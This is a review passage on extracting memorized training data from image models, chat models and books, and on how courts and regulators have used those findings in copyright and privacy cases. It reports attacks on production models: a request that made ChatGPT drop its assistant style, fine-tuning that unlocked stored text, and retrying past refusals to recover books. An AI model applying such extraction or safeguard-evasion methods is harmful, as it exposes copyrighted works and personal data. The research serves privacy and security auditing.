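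In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took their two main steps from the GPT-2 attack, generating many samples and then using membership inference to find the likely copies. Carlini, Tramèr and Wallace worked on both papers. The team adapted the *k*-eidetic definition to count close matches instead of exact ones, because a copied image is rarely identical in every pixel. They could not use perplexity, because an ordinary user of an image model sees only the finished picture. Instead, they looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same image, which is unusual because each attempt starts from different noise.

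"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" mainly targeted Stable Diffusion, a public model trained on 160 million images. The researchers generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated training images, 175 million in all. Under a strict distance measure, 94 training images matched a generated picture, and a check by eye found 13 more near-copies. More than half of the extracted images were photographs of a recognizable person.

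Most of these images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, partly because the search covered only heavily repeated images. The team therefore also tried images that were unusually different from the rest. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 they tried. Imagen, a larger model from Google with a smaller training set, reproduced three out of 500, and each of the three appeared only once in its training data. Repetition evidently makes copying much more likely, but some models can memorize an image without it.

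Better image models also leaked more about their training data. The team trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, and tested them at different stages of training. As the generated images improved, the share of training images that membership inference could detect rose from 7% to nearly 100%, with 1% of other images wrongly flagged.

Deduplicating the training data does not fully prevent image models from copying it. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from several newer systems, including some whose developers had deduplicated the data. Some outputs kept most of a training image but changed part of it. A simple comparison can miss such a copy, because recognizing it requires finding the original and masking out the changed part.

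*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, still links repetition closely to extraction in large models, and adds that text-guided models are easier to extract from than those that generate without a prompt. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that without a prompt, an attacker cannot steer the model towards a memorized image. The survey also lists canary audits among the defences that the 2023 team proposed, so the method from *The Secret Sharer* has carried over to images. It warns that canaries may understate leakage in models that leak less, much as Panda and colleagues found for text.

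### Chat models

Chat products at first looked much safer than the models in these experiments. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to answer as a helpful assistant and decline some requests. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, with the same kind of random snippets they had used on GPT-J. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced were part of a 50-token match with their web collection. For a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation, the figure was 0.85%.

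The team then found an unusual kind of request that made the chat model abandon its assistant style and produce web-like text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), gives the total as 27,171. The passages included parts of novels, computer code and personal contact details. Of 15,000 outputs checked, 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in the web collection.

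OpenAI has not published the training data, so the team confirmed each passage by finding an exact match of at least 50 tokens in their nine terabytes of web text. This method misses many passages. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, but only 70 were in their collection. A real attacker might not have such a collection, so they also tried the zlib comparison from the GPT-2 attack. Over 30% of the outputs it flagged were on the web, which is accurate enough to help an attacker.

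To test whether assistant training had removed the memorized text, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, though it had already produced all of them. The sibling model completed 75%. The chat model evidently still stored the passages, and assistant training had only made it less likely to produce them in normal conversation. Anyone who ran the standard test on the chat model alone would have concluded that it had memorized very little.

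Nasr, Rando and colleagues found further evidence when they gave ChatGPT some extra training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. The model then produced text from its original training data in more than 23% of attempts. Such brief training could hardly have taught the model all that text, so the training must have made text it had already stored easier to extract. Developers would therefore learn more by testing a model before its assistant training, but outsiders can do this only if the developer releases that earlier version, which OpenAI had not done.

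On 30 August 2023, the researchers told OpenAI about the first attack, then waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT then began to flag such requests as violations of its terms of service. By 2025 the original attack no longer worked, but Nasr, Rando and colleagues thought the underlying weakness remained. They expected the attack through additional training to be harder to fix without major changes to the service.

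### Whole books

An author can learn very little from an average rate about whether a model has memorized a particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, an unauthorized collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They picked half of the books at random and the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

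The team moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each point they calculated the probability that the model, given 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly, and they counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. The threshold is demanding because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. They also tested novels published after the models' training ended. In one, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the matches in other books.

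Results varied greatly, even among models trained on Books3. The table gives the share of each book covered by passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing on each attempt.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.4% | 0.34% |

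Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% was extractable. Popularity probably matters because famous books are quoted and copied all over the web. Developers' choices must matter too, because the newer of the two Llama models in the table memorized far more of *Harry Potter*, even though both are similar in size and come from the same company.

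A low score can also reflect a short prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, but nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Given only a few opening words of *Harry Potter*, the model produced an almost exact copy of the whole book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case.

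These models had no assistant training and no filters on their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, looked for whole books in four commercial products, in August and September 2025. They tried eleven copyrighted books and two in the public domain, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Two of the products continued a book's opening when asked directly, and for the other two the researchers first had to get around the safeguards. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered these shares:

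| Product | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Most experiments on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright, but Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, about 3,700 words. None of the four products could continue a novel published in July 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data.

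The figures do not rank the products by how much they memorize, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and usually report the single most successful run. GPT-4.1's low score is especially hard to interpret, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the low score was partly due to refusals rather than a lack of memorization. They notified all four companies in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the products when the 90-day waiting period ended in December.

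## Use of the findings in copyright and privacy disputes

When a model can reproduce a song or a phone number, a court may have to decide whether the model itself contains it. If a model contains a copy of a song, hosting or distributing the model may infringe copyright even if a filter stops users from seeing the lyrics. If it contains personal data, European law may let a person demand changes to the model as well as its answers.

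Lawyers on both sides have used extraction research that was done for other purposes. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, warns that the experiments look for personal details rather than literature, focus on the worst case and give only minimum estimates of memorization. In Carlini's view, the one fact they establish that matters for copyright is that models sometimes output their training data.

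### Opposite rulings in Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, about whether a model contains copies of works it was trained on. In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The companies did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and it replied with altered but recognizable versions. The Munich Regional Court I held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, ordered OpenAI to stop copying them without permission, and held it liable for damages.

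The published ruling, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), cites the GPT-2 paper directly and lists all twelve authors, including Erlingsson. The judges used the paper and two later works only to show that models in general can contain training data and that people can extract it. To decide whether OpenAI's models had memorized these nine lyrics, the judges compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers.

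OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by setting up custom assistants described as experts in lyrics. To show that users can steer a model into producing protected text, it presented a riddle of thirteen questions whose one-word answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, whose short questions were nothing like it. That seems right, because the riddle leads the model to each word in turn, while GEMA's questions gave it little more than a title. The judges also ruled out that the model had produced the lyrics by chance, given their length and complexity.

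OpenAI's main defence was that its models store no specific training data. It said that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset, and that the probabilities of particular words arise only when the model processes a prompt. LG München I held that the exact mechanism does not matter. It read German and EU law as defining a copy as any physical fixation that allows people to perceive the work, even if they need a machine to do so. An MP3 file is a copy even though compression discards much of the recording. GEMA also did not have to point to a separate part of the model that held the lyrics.

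EU law also has an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The judges accepted that it can cover copies made while preparing training data, but not lasting copies inside a model, which serve no further analysis. OpenAI's statement that its models were not designed to reproduce training data counted against it on this point. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This could affect far more than the nine songs in the case, because OpenAI had told the court that it could not completely prevent memorized output. The case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

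In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs, having accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that Getty argued it was, because making the model would have infringed copyright in the UK.

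In *Stability AI v Getty*, the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible object such as a model can be an infringing copy, but only if it is or contains a reproduction of the work. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges considered nine texts and outputs that reproduced them. Getty's remaining claim depended on how Stability had made the model, not on whether a user could recover a particular photograph from it. The London finding may well be correct for Getty's photographs, but it would be wrong as a general description of Stable Diffusion, because the diffusion study extracted about a hundred training images from that model. Getty had cited the study in a court filing, but Carlini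 notes that none of the extracted images were Getty's.

Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point the judge said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. If it wins on that ground, a model could infringe copyright in the UK without having memorized anything.

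### From lyrics to melodies

The same Munich court applied its reasoning to music in LG München I (2026), a ruling of 31 July 2026 against Suno, whose model generates songs. GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs, with no instructions about melody or harmony, and the judges again found that the model contained copies. Suno objected that making an output more probable is not the same as storing a copy. The judges replied that probability could be relevant only to the factual question of whether the model had memorized a work, not to whether a memorized work is legally a copy.

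GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, then chose the output that most clearly resembled each song. This weakens the evidence a little, because a chance resemblance is up to 176 times as likely to appear in the best of 176 outputs as in a single one. That hardly matters for a long melody but might for a short hook. GEMA could have checked for chance resemblances by running similar prompts for songs released after Suno trained its model, as Cooper and colleagues did with new novels.

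GEMA also argued that Suno must have known about memorization since a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, presumably the GPT-2 paper. The judges made no such finding. Suno was considering an appeal after the ruling, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*.

### Is a memorized work a copy?

The 2025 Munich ruling also cites *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), which gives the fullest argument that a model can contain copies. (Cooper later led the study of books.) They define a work as memorized if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work. They argue that memorization happens during training and the output only reveals it, so the copy exists before anyone types a prompt. They accept that much of what models learn is general and involves no copying of this kind.

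OpenAI's defence in Munich contains the best reply. Researchers call a text memorized when a model can produce it, but being able to produce a text is different from storing it. The output also depends on the prompt and on random choices during generation. With enough help, a model can produce a text that was not in its training data, as the riddle shows, so the possibility of extracting a text does not by itself prove that the model stored it.

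The reply is much weaker when the model gets little help, and the amount of help can be measured. At the book study's threshold, the model has a 0.1% chance of producing the passage, so at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of the information has to come from luck. For almost every passage in the novel published after training, about 50 bits or more would have to come from luck. The other 40 bits are hard to explain except by training on the book or on copies of it.

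Cooper and Grimmelmann clearly have the better argument when a model produces lyrics in response to a song's title. The case is harder when a model produces a passage only once in a thousand attempts, and only after being given a long quotation from the same book. Their definition does not specify how much prompting is too much, and the Munich judges did not need to decide because GEMA's prompts were simple.

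### The research in American disputes

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot. They claimed Copilot reproduced their code without its copyright information, such as the author's name. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed this claim in June 2024 because the law required identical copies and the programmers had not plausibly alleged any. Their contract claims survived, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports.

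The programmers had relied on "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models", a successor to the two papers. The judge was unpersuaded because the study did not concern the programmers' code and reported that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". The programmers had also conceded that Copilot more often produced modified code. Carlini quoted the judge's reasoning and agreed with it, adding that the study measured models without the further training that products receive. As with books, an average rate cannot show whether a model memorized a particular programmer's file.

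The programmers appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments in February 2026 on whether the law requires identical copies. The judges seemed sceptical of the programmers' case, according to Miller and Robertson's *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *Doe 1 v. Github*, lists no decision. If the court rejects the requirement, near-copies would count too, and models produce those more often than exact copies.

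Defendants have overstated the findings in the other direction. One filing argued that researchers had generated 175 million images and found only about a hundred copies of training data. Carlini says 175 million is the wrong denominator because it counts every repeated attempt at the same caption. Even a rate per caption would be misleading, because the team was looking for privacy leaks, and a search for artworks might have found many more copies. In another case, DeviantArt, an online art platform, used the same low count to argue for dismissal. The judge refused to end the lawsuit on that basis because the plaintiffs disputed what the sample showed.

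The US Copyright Office took a position close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's in its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training. The Office, whose view does not bind the courts, concluded that copying a model's weights may infringe copyright if the model has memorized substantial protected expression from the works in question. Showing this requires evidence about individual works, which the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* lacked.

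The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that GPT models had memorized its articles. Cooper and Grimmelmann open their essay with this allegation. The newspaper submitted about a hundred examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long stretches of its articles. OpenAI answered that such output was a rare bug, and that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get it, using prompts that contained parts of the articles.

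Both sides may be right about the facts. Giving a model the start of an article is the standard test for discoverable memorization, and a long, exact continuation is good evidence that the model has stored the text, even if the prompt is unusual, but poor evidence that ordinary readers use ChatGPT in place of a subscription. Whether they do matters for fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation" by Authors Alliance.

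OpenAI used the phrase "rare bug" in Munich too, and LG München I turned it against the company, reasoning that songwriters who put lyrics online could not have consented to a kind of copying that OpenAI itself regarded as an error.

The absence of memorization has also affected American fair-use rulings. According to JUVE Patent's summary, the Munich court read *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as finding AI training to be fair use largely because the models did not reproduce the original works for users. Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the second case, wrote *Sandman Slim*, which the models in the book study had barely memorized. An author whose book a model had memorized almost completely would have a stronger case.

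### Does a model hold personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators consider the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. If a model counts as such information, storing it is processing personal data, and its owner needs a legal basis.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and records numerical relationships between them, which in the authority's view no longer carry information about any individual. People could therefore exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and answers, but not over the model. The authority knew about extraction attacks but doubted that they were practical enough to change the legal position.

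The canary experiments count against this argument. The model in *The Secret Sharer* also turned a secret number into parameters, yet it ranked that number first among a billion candidates, so breaking up the text evidently does not always destroy the information. Hamburg's point about how much effort an attack takes is stronger, but that effort differs from model to model and cannot support a rule for all of them.

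In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, told regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data from it or obtain the data through queries, even by accident. Regulators should judge this on the developer's evidence, including tests of resistance to membership inference and to the reproduction of training data. They can therefore ask developers to run the kinds of attack that the GPT-2 paper and its successors describe.

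The reliability of such evidence depends on the attack used to produce it. The result can depend on which passages the tester picks, as with VaultGemma, and a chat model may refuse to produce text it still stores. A regulator who accepted a weak test could easily classify a model that leaks training data as anonymous.

Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, argues that under American law a model's weights alone cannot violate anyone's privacy. The paper is an issue brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, a policy institute, and cites both *The Secret Sharer* and the GPT-2 paper. Stout reviews the federal statutes and finds that each regulates certain organizations and acts. The health privacy law, for instance, covers health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, and mainly restricts how they use and disclose patients' information. None of these laws treats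 a model's weights as records, so a violation would require a disclosure or misuse.

This legal argument would hold even if memorization were common, but Stout's technical case is weaker. The brief treats the 0.1% confirmed minimum in the GPT-2 study as the actual copying rate. It also describes phone numbers as predictable text that models memorize easily, and claims that unpredictable text such as narrative prose rarely reappears. But a phone number is mostly arbitrary digits, much like a canary, and several models have reproduced long passages from novels.

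The brief is also too confident about California, where Stout says privacy law does not expressly treat model weights as personal information. Under a 2024 amendment, AB 1008, personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. The amendment does not mention weights by name, but it makes it much harder to argue that only the output counts as personal information.

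### Privacy risks that memorization tests miss

Some privacy researchers think their field pays too much attention to memorization. Brown, Lee, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that whether information is private depends on who shares it, with whom and for what purpose. A diagnosis that a patient tells a friend is acceptable to share in one conversation and private in another, even though the words may be identical. Software that masks names and card numbers cannot recognize the difference.

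Brown and colleagues add that a record for differential privacy is also hard to define in private conversations, since one person's secret may appear in many messages, including some that other people wrote. They conclude that developers should train models on text its authors meant for the public. This would avoid many of these problems but rule out much of the text developers now use, and it is often hard to tell what an author intended.

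The criticism came partly from within the same line of research, since Katherine Lee and Florian Tramèr worked on both this paper and the GPT-2 attack. The GPT-2 paper had already treated memorization as a privacy violation when a model reveals information outside the setting for which someone shared it, even if the information was public, such as a phone number posted as the contact for a software project. However, the paper measured memorization by counting copied text, and later researchers mostly adopted that method.

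In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on AI and privacy and concluded that memorization gets far more attention than its share of the harm deserves. A model can work out where someone lives from remarks in their posts without having memorized anything about them. An AI agent with access to a user's email can pass on a private message that was never in any training set. Companies also collect and keep what users type into chatbots. Deduplicating the training data does not reduce these risks, and a canary audit cannot detect them.

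Stout makes the related point that word-for-word copying is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy harm, but uses it to argue for lighter regulation of models. Mireshghallah and Li want researchers and regulators to cover more of the ways AI systems expose people. Their criticism of the field's priorities is fair, but it does not make the memorization results less reliable. Memorization gets more attention partly because it is easier to test. A researcher can check whether a model has copied a phone number by comparing two strings, but no equally simple test shows whether an agent should have mentioned a user's illness to their employer.
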